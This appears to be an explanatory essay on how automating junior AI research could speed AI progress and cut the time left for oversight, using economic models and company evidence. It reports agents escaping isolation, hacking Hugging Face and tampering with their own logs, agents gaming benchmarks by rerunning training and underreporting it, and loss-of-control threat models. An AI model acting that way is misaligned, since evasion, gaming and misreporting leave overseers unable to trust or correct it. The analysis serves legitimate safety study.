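# How automating junior AI research speeds up AI progress, and why that speed is a risk

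## What it means to automate junior research, and why speed could be dangerous

Since 2025, AI companies have given AI agents a growing share of the research that improves their models. These agents work through a task by themselves, writing code, running it and correcting what fails. Companies would once have given much of this work to junior researchers. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a target that its chief executive Sam Altman had set in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), states that staff still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

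The same people are still in charge, so the concern is about pace. Agents that do junior research could make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, and supervisors would then have less time and attention for each new system before the next one arrives. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that benefits such as medical cures could also come sooner. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

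### What the research intern does

OpenAI defines a "research intern" narrowly. The system must be able to do "well-defined" research "under human direction", and some of the work should be long enough to occupy a skilled person for "a few days".

A task is well-defined when someone has decided beforehand what to do and what counts as success. "Train this small model on each of these three data sets and report which version scores best" is well-defined, but "Make the next model better at long projects" is not. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its Claude models in its own research, describes a well-defined test that staff give each new model. They ask it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and never has to decide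 whether speed is the right goal.

"Under human direction" means that a person assigns the task, can step in along the way and decides what to do with the result. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

The "few days" refers to how long a task would take a skilled person, and the agent may need far less time. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer pointed Claude at the problem with little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same job would ordinarily take two to three days. OpenAI's definition includes tasks that take days, but it doesn't specify how often the system succeeds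 at them.

eWeek describes agents working in parallel around each researcher, each handling a limited part of the job, so the word "intern" is misleading because it suggests a single helper. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

### From fixing a bug to choosing the goal

Anthropic describes a career ladder that makes it clearer what research work remains for people. New employees carry out tasks someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, and so what the team should build next quarter.

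Research work ranges from *execution* to *direction-setting*. Execution is carrying out research that someone else has specified, including writing code, running experiments, fixing faults and analysing output. Direction-setting is choosing which research problems to pursue, which results to trust, and when to continue, scale up or stop. Anthropic says that Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals.

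The boundary is moving in the middle of the ladder. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, though the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. An agent can thus work out its own method while people still make all the decisions about direction.

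OpenAI found a similar division when it sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. That small share is weaker evidence of the division than it looks, because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for the project takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities is stronger evidence.

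### What AI progress is made from

Whether faster execution matters depends on what makes models improve. There are three main inputs. *Compute* is the computing power companies use to train models, run them and test research ideas. *Data* is the text, code, images and practice problems that models learn from. *Research labour* is all the thinking and practical work that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it.

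More compute and data can greatly improve a model without much new thinking. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent, but GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code.

Research labour has its quickest effect through better methods. *Algorithmic progress* means improving methods so that the same capability takes less compute. Researchers can measure it by holding performance fixed and tracking how much less compute is needed over time. Forethought collects several such measurements. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute required to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every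 eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months.

*Effective compute* combines the two sources of improvement in one number:

E = A × C

Effective compute, E, is the physical compute used to train a model, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A, with both measured relative to some starting date. Suppose a company triples its compute and also finds methods that need only half as much compute for the same result. Then C = 3, A = 2 and E = 6, and the new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on six times the original compute. Effective compute can therefore grow even when the stock of chips does not. If A doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year.

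Effective compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Some advances change what a model can do rather than reduce the compute needed for something it could already do. Training on human feedback, one of Forethought's examples, turned systems that imitated internet text into useful assistants, and an estimate of the compute saved captures little of that change.

The distinction between A and C also explains why automated research could affect AI progress quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately.

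### The argument and where it can fail

The case for treating this speed as a risk has four links:

1. Automated execution multiplies research labour.
2. More research labour speeds up capability progress.
3. Faster capability progress leaves less checking for each step.
4. Less checking raises the chance of a catastrophe.

Any step in the chain can fail, partly or completely, so a large gain at the start may shrink to a small one by the end.

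If AI agents take over the execution of research, a researcher who used to spend most of the week on it can direct several projects instead of one. Anthropic argues that this would speed up its work even if Claude never acquired good judgement about which problems to pursue. The gain disappears if supervising and correcting the agents takes as many hours as they save. This could happen, because current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work, as Chan and colleagues note.

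Extra labour then has to turn into better models. Chan and colleagues approach this from the opposite direction: if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This is persuasive about losing labour and less so about adding it. A company that lost nine tenths of its researchers would leave chips idle, while one that gained ten times as many would have them queueing for the same chips. The paper itself lists four frictions:

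- diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement tends to need more research than the last;
- limited compute and data;
- tasks that resist automation;
- processes that simply take time, such as training runs of three months or more.

Experts at a workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about how fast and how important the automation of AI research would be. Newer evidence points towards acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings to mean that a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy has already been crossed.

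Why should faster progress mean less checking? Call a fixed gain in capability a step. *Oversight capacity* is the amount of AI work that people, with their tools, can examine well enough to catch serious problems. The checking that a step receives is then the oversight capacity available each month multiplied by the number of months the step takes:

checking per step = capacity per month × months per step

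If a step that used to take eight months takes four, and the capacity for checking stays the same, the step gets half as much checking. *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, warns that faster progress could outpace the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks, and developing and testing safeguards. A month earlier, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* reported that progress had already outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems.

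The arithmetic assumes that the capacity to check work stays fixed, and it may not. Agents can also review code and run safety experiments, which OpenAI gives as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher. If AI increased checking capacity as much as it increased the work to check, faster progress would be no less safe by this argument. But OpenAI also says it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether oversight can keep up.

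One of the two kinds of catastrophe is a loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people can no longer stop or correct them. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could corrupt the development of their successors, or they could break out of the environments meant to contain them. There is a small precedent for a breakout. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had set about 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. The incident was not a catastrophe, but the agents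 were doing work that people had assigned to them, an arrangement that is supposed to keep people in charge.

The other kind is misuse, above all for cyber or biological attack. Speed is dangerous here because remedies can lag behind threats. AI might speed up attack and defence about equally in cybersecurity, but less evenly in biology. It could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Having less time between one dangerous capability and the next therefore hurts defenders more than attackers.

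Even if AI systems are checked less, catastrophe may not follow. A missed flaw in a weak system does little harm, and some flaws would escape a longer examination anyway. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does in general, which would give society more time to respond.

### An older and stronger idea

The statistician I. J. Good made a more dramatic version of this argument in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was in favour of building the machine, and opened the paper's abstract by claiming that human survival depends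 on building it early.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the current name for AI systems developing their own more capable successors. In the full sense of the term, they do so without human involvement. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

Automating junior research could be dangerous even if AI never sets its own goals and progress doesn't keep accelerating. If progress doubles in speed once and then holds steady, every later step takes half as long, and people have half the time to check it. Anthropic describes a future of roughly this sort, in which AI development is substantially automated but people still set directions and judge results, and considers it the likely one on present evidence.

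This more modest claim also means that people can still slow the research, because those who choose the experiments can run fewer of them or wait. Competition discourages them from doing so. A statement that Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduced on his website describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, on the same weekend OpenAI published its account of the research intern, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

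## How automated execution multiplies the work of the people in charge

Agents let the people who choose the experiments run many more of them. The increase depends on how these people divide their time between execution and setting direction. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the size of the increase for a given split.

### Amdahl's law

Take a project that costs a researcher 100 hours. A share p of those hours goes on execution and the rest, 1 − p, on direction-setting. If agents make execution s times faster, it now takes p/s of the original time, while direction-setting takes as long as it did before. The *labour uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies effective research labour, is the old time divided by the new:

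labour uplift = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 90 of them spent on execution and 10 on setting direction. If agents make execution ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, an uplift of 100/19, or about 5.3. If execution takes 80 of the 100 hours instead, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours and the uplift is only about 3.6.

The uplift cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), because somebody would still have to set the direction even if execution took no time.

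| Share of time on execution (p) | Uplift when s = 10 | Uplift when s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Better agents help a lot in the top row and hardly at all in the bottom two, so their benefit depends heavily on p. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a "single-digit fraction" of the work, which would mean a ceiling above ten. A researcher who spends most of the week reading, thinking and arguing about what to try next belongs near the bottom of the table.

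Hours spent supervising the agents reduce the speed-up s. If the researcher in the first example needs another 10 hours to check the agents' work, the project takes 29 hours and the uplift drops from 5.3 to 3.4.

### What the formula leaves out

People change what they do when part of their work takes little time or effort. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this, because it gives the speedup for the same project done in the same way.

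The researcher in the first example has 81 hours to spare. She could start four more projects like the first. She could also think for longer about which project to start, or run forty versions of an experiment instead of four and use the results to decide. Economists describe this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Amdahl's law is the case where σ is zero and every project needs execution and direction-setting in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, the uplift becomes s^p, which has no ceiling. With p = 0.9 and s = 10, it is 7.9, compared with 5.3 under Amdahl's law. With p = 0.8, it is 6.3 instead of 3.6. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether running many experiments can substitute for choosing them carefully.

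Agents also work while the researcher is doing something else, so one person can steer several projects at once. Running ten projects side by side produces more results, but doesn't make any of them finish sooner. It also divides the researcher's attention. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes should count as more research labour than the short time Claude took, but less than four years, because no one at Anthropic had thought the job worth four years.

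### Inferring an uplift from eight times as much code

The obvious way to measure the uplift is a controlled trial in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer (Quartz, 2026). METR tried again with newer tools, but by February 2026 many developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the speed-up, since the developers who gain most from AI are likely to decline to take part. Timing developers had also become difficult because some now ran several agents at once.

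So researchers have had to infer the uplift from other evidence. The most widely discussed figure is the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge, or accept into the company's shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) puts the share at 90% by October. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

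In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate *researcher uplift*, the factor by which a researcher's total useful output had risen. He assumed that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI has sped up only coding, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one.

His simplest model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is the case where σ is 1. If M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that coding took before AI, then

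researcher uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result depends on the share of researchers' time that coding is assumed to have taken. If it were a third instead of half, the same formula would give exactly 2, and at a quarter it would give 1.7. Kwa says that half is roughly the median of what people tell him is reasonable, and that he is quite unsure of it.

His second model allows σ to vary. One would expect this to change the answer a great deal, as it did in the example above, but it barely does:

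| σ between coding and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The reason is that the eightfold rise is already known, and the other quantities have to fit it. If code is little use without other work to match, researchers will move hours away from coding. They can then only have produced eight times as much code if each hour of coding became far more productive, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers will spend more of their hours coding, and a speed-up of four or five is enough to explain the figures. Both cases give an estimate near 2.8. This agreement is partly luck, because the effect of σ on the uplift is, to a first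 approximation, proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2. That expression is zero when M is about 7.4, so the estimate varies least with σ when the rise is close to eightfold.

The table also rules out the strict version of Amdahl's law. If σ were zero and coding took half the time, code output could at most double, however fast the agents were, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before. Kwa also rejects any σ below about 0.5, because he doubts that staff code more than 23 times faster per hour or spend less than 17% of their time coding. This inference holds only if the extra code is useful.

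His third model relaxes that condition a little. It divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, and assumes that when AI speeds up routine scripts ninefold, it speeds up high-stakes code only twofold. The uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5. He thinks it could be higher, because AI probably helps with reading, writing and analysis as well. A speed-up of 1.3 on that other work would raise the first model's estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

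The uplift could also be lower. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If AI has inflated Anthropic's line count by a factor in the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is close to 2. Researchers may also be producing code of little value. Kwa gives examples from METR, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Some people may be coding more because it has become fun.

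The note gives Kwa's opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. He points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's first formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worries about who counts as a contributor in Anthropic's figures.

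Rush is right that the value of M is the models' weak point. The models hold up well under different assumptions about how coding and other work combine (σ), but no choice of σ can correct a bad value of M. Anthropic could settle much of this by examining what its extra code does, which outsiders cannot do.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Better evidence about what happens between writing code and finishing software comes from outside the AI companies. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is built. It compared the output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

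The gains grew with each generation of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer took the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone took it to 180%. But the gains were smaller at later stages of production. Developers with all three kinds of tool wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, but they made 2.8 times as many commits, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and put out only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people can use. The supply of new apps in four large app stores rose overall, though by different amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores.

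Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links. Every stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding what belongs in a release. They estimate that σ between the two is 0.25, so more code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. In their model, if human effort stays fixed and code becomes unlimited, output at the next stage rises by a factor of at most

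(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which a stage's output grows when it receives 1% more from below. With σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.5, an infinite supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 26%.

Kwa needs a σ of at least 0.5, but his σ and the GitHub model's measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. His describes researchers who can move their hours from one kind of work to another, while the GitHub model holds human effort at the later stages fixed. A low σ also doesn't by itself lower his estimate. With a σ of 0.25, his second model still gives an uplift of about 2.5, but only if Anthropic's staff now code some 270 times faster per hour and spend less than 2% of their time coding. Those figures are absurd, so a σ as low as 0.25 would be a reason to think that many of the extra lines of code are worth less than the old ones were.

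The GitHub results support that suspicion. Lines of code rose 17-fold while releases rose 1.3-fold. If Anthropic's eightfold rise shrank in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, the uplift would be about 1.2.

That is probably too pessimistic for AI research. Much research code has a single user, who runs it the same day and never has to package it for others. The study also covers public projects, not companies' internal software. As Quartz notes, code written today may ship months later, and agents that work alone only became widely available in mid-2025. But research has late stages too, in which someone has to interpret an experiment, decide whether to believe it and fit the result into the next model. These two sources do not do much to narrow the wide range of 1.2 to 2.8 for the uplift.

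### Does volume help without taste?

Many researchers would say that these calculations measure the wrong thing, because progress depends mainly on *research taste*, the judgement needed to choose good research directions. On their view, a company that multiplies everything except taste will run many more experiments without making many more discoveries.

A made-up example shows when this is right. A researcher has a hundred ideas, ranked by promise, and time to test the best ten. Each of those has a 10% chance of working, so she expects one success. Agents now let her test all hundred. If the other ninety are just as promising, she can expect ten successes. But if she is good at ranking ideas, the other ninety are less likely to work. If each has a 1% chance, they add only 0.9 expected successes, so running ten times as many tests less than doubles her results. The better researchers are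 at picking ideas, the less they gain from testing the rest. Every test also uses compute.

Something like this already happens at Anthropic, which reports having far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue, and a queue of code waiting for human review.

Anthropic replies that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. It names two recent ones, the Transformer (the architecture of today's leading models) and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input. Ideas on that scale arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this kind of work.

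*Automating AI Research*, an issue of Clark's newsletter Import AI, makes the same case at greater length. Clark argues that AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity, because much of it consists of rerunning earlier experiments with different settings, which software can choose. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but argues that it may not need to, since even a fairly uncreative system could push itself forward, though more slowly than a creative one. He also co-wrote Anthropic's account, so the two pieces make a single argument.

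The argument is good on breakthroughs but weaker on taste, because researchers use judgement every day to decide which part of a model to enlarge or which of five suspicious results to chase. In the example, Anthropic and Clark need the ideas on the list to get worse only slowly, so that the fiftieth is still worth trying. Clark's description of ordinary progress makes this believable for engineering and tuning, but offers little evidence about research where most ideas fail.

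Anthropic also argues that agents speed up its work even if Claude never acquires taste. This argument does not depend on what research is like. People would supply the taste, and the pace of the work would be limited by how many good decisions they can make in a week.

### Testing execution and taste

Agents are now extremely good at tasks where somebody else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. The clearest evidence is a test Anthropic gives each new model, in which the model tries to speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025. Clark lists later scores of 16.5 times in November, 30 times in February 2026 and 52 times in April, the last with Claude Mythos Preview. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the figure depends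 on how slow the starting code was. The comparison with a person on the same task is more informative, and it shows execution far above human level. The test doesn't measure taste, because the agent chooses only how to reach a goal it has been given.

Optimisation in general also may not have sped up as much. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gathered historical records for seven long-running optimisation problems, including training a small language model quickly and multiplying matrices, and found no clear acceleration as of August.

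Anthropic's next-step test comes closer to measuring taste. From sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, the company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

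The test only used moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so those numbers don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also ran it on 127 moments when the person's next move had been strong, and there the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. Together, the two results imply that a model which replaced the researcher at every step would choose the better move more than half the time only if more than two thirds of the researcher's moves were mistakes. A model could still be valuable as a second opinion if the researcher can tell when to listen to it. The rise from 51% to 64% within half a year is real progress in choosing the next move in an investigation that a person had already decided to conduct, though a Claude model was the judge.

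Epoch AI set its agents a harder task in InnovationEval, which *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises. Each agent had to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen this method. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips.

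Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which seems to have copied older techniques, achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working that its only aim was "to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report gave these reruns a brief mention, while Sol's omitted them. A researcher would have had to check everything, which adds to the hours that agents cannot save.

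A lack of taste may not fully explain this. Newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still scored below the human paper even though they had apparently memorised it during training. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild the published method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. Agents are much less reliable at getting a delicate training method to work than at making code run fast, though both are kinds of execution.

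The comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because it is with a single successful paper. A typical human team with the same chips might well have found nothing either.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study by Princeton researchers and their collaborators, found a cleaner split between the two skills. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' own authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented the weak negative results as findings. When automated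 reviewers pointed out the flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on. They left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, but when the test was repeated on one of the papers with a different model, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

Research taste matters less when a benchmark can substitute for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce faults that public tests already measure, and found that giving them experienced researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results. Agents should therefore help most in the parts of AI research that have a trustworthy score, such as making training cheaper, and least where the hard part is knowing what would count as an answer.

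All of these open-ended tests have the agent work alone, which is not how companies use it. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that an AI's failure at independent research is no evidence of how much it speeds up people. The relevant measure is how long a researcher takes to get from an idea to a result. Even without good ideas of their own, agents shorten that time by turning instructions into code, running experiments, and flagging odd data and failures.

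The Princeton experiment shows how much a little direction might help. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course over the following days. A supervisor who checked on them the first evening could have sent them back to the original question. That might have taken the supervisor an hour, but someone running twenty agents would have needed twenty such hours.

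## How extra research labour becomes faster capability progress

On simple assumptions, ten times as much research labour would make a company's models improve about twice as fast. The gain is less than tenfold because researchers have to test their ideas on scarce compute, and because better methods are only one of the reasons that models improve.

### Testing ideas takes compute

To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train models with and without it and compare the results, which takes a great many chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its models and the other 90% for experiments. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers considered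 how fast progress would be if AI supplied abundant labour, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

The Cobb-Douglas formula, which Kwa applied to coding and other work, can also describe how labour and compute combine:

research output = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

Research output means the speed of algorithmic progress, and compute means only the compute available for experiments. Labour and compute both equal 1 before AI speeds up research. The exponent a sets how much labour matters. If labour and compute both double, output doubles. If labour grows tenfold and compute stays the same, output grows by a factor of 10^a, or about 3.2 when a = 1/2.

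Nobody has measured the exponent *a* well. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research uses 0.55 in the April 2026 post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, but finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. Over that range, a tenfold uplift speeds up algorithmic progress 2 to 5 times.

Spending can help estimate a, because a company that buys the cheapest mix of inputs will spend a share a of its research budget on labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a = 1/3, the tenfold uplift would give a factor of 2.2. The true share for research may be higher, since the cost of a model probably includes its final training run as well as the experiments. At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as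 the only input, partly to simplify the mathematics, so a is zero and extra researchers contribute nothing.

Running agents also uses chips. If a company runs them on a fifth of its experimental compute, a tenfold labour uplift gives √(10 × 0.8), or 2.8, instead of 3.2. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute companies use to run AI for research.

### Better methods are only part of progress

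Because effective compute is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods, the growth rates of the two add, and faster algorithmic progress speeds up only one part of the total. If w is the share of past growth that came from better methods, and s is the factor by which those methods now improve faster, then

acceleration factor = w × s + (1 − w)

The *acceleration factor* is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to AI research. If methods and training compute had contributed equally, w is 1/2, and a tenfold labour uplift gives an acceleration factor of (3.2 + 1)/2, or about 2.1.

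For example, suppose that methods used to become three times as efficient every year while training compute also tripled, so effective compute grew ninefold a year. If methods now improve 3.2 times as fast and training compute keeps growing as before, a ninefold gain takes a little under six months.

The equal split is a reasonable guess, but the evidence allows others. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 3 to 10 times a year, and an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. If training compute has grown as fast as the stock of chips, methods account for between 48% and 66% of the growth in effective compute, and the acceleration factor is between 2.0 and 2.4. That range may be too narrow, because Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could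 change some estimates of algorithmic progress by close to a factor of ten.

### When labour is a poor substitute for compute

Under Cobb-Douglas, a company can always make up for a shortage of chips with enough extra labour. A more general formula, with *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES), drops that assumption:

research output = [a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

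The elasticity σ now measures how easily labour substitutes for experimental compute, which is a different question from how easily code substitutes for a researcher's other work. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ = 1. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weights, the formula becomes

research output = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

If research labour increases tenfold and compute stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 2/(0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. If capability progress comes equally from better methods and from training compute, it speeds up overall by a factor of 1.4. Even unlimited labour could at most double research output, because the compute term in the denominator stays at 1. The arithmetic is the same as Amdahl's law for a project in which only half the work gets faster.

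| Labour uplift | Algorithmic progress, σ = 1 | Overall, σ = 1 | Algorithmic progress, σ = 0.5 | Overall, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | No ceiling | 2 | 1.5 |

The choice of formula hardly matters when the uplift is small, but at a hundredfold uplift it determines whether the predicted result is a transformation of the field or a moderate improvement.

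### How tight is the compute bottleneck?

Which formula is more accurate depends on how much more people and agents can learn from the same chips by thinking harder. They can choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, remove waste from code and test ideas on smaller models. If these savings run out quickly, labour is a poor substitute for compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure σ. It uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee, and they did. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which would make compute and labour even more interchangeable than under Cobb-Douglas.

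But the companies' largest models were growing too, and experiments may have to be large to be informative about large models. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second analysis, which counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford. Each of these experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

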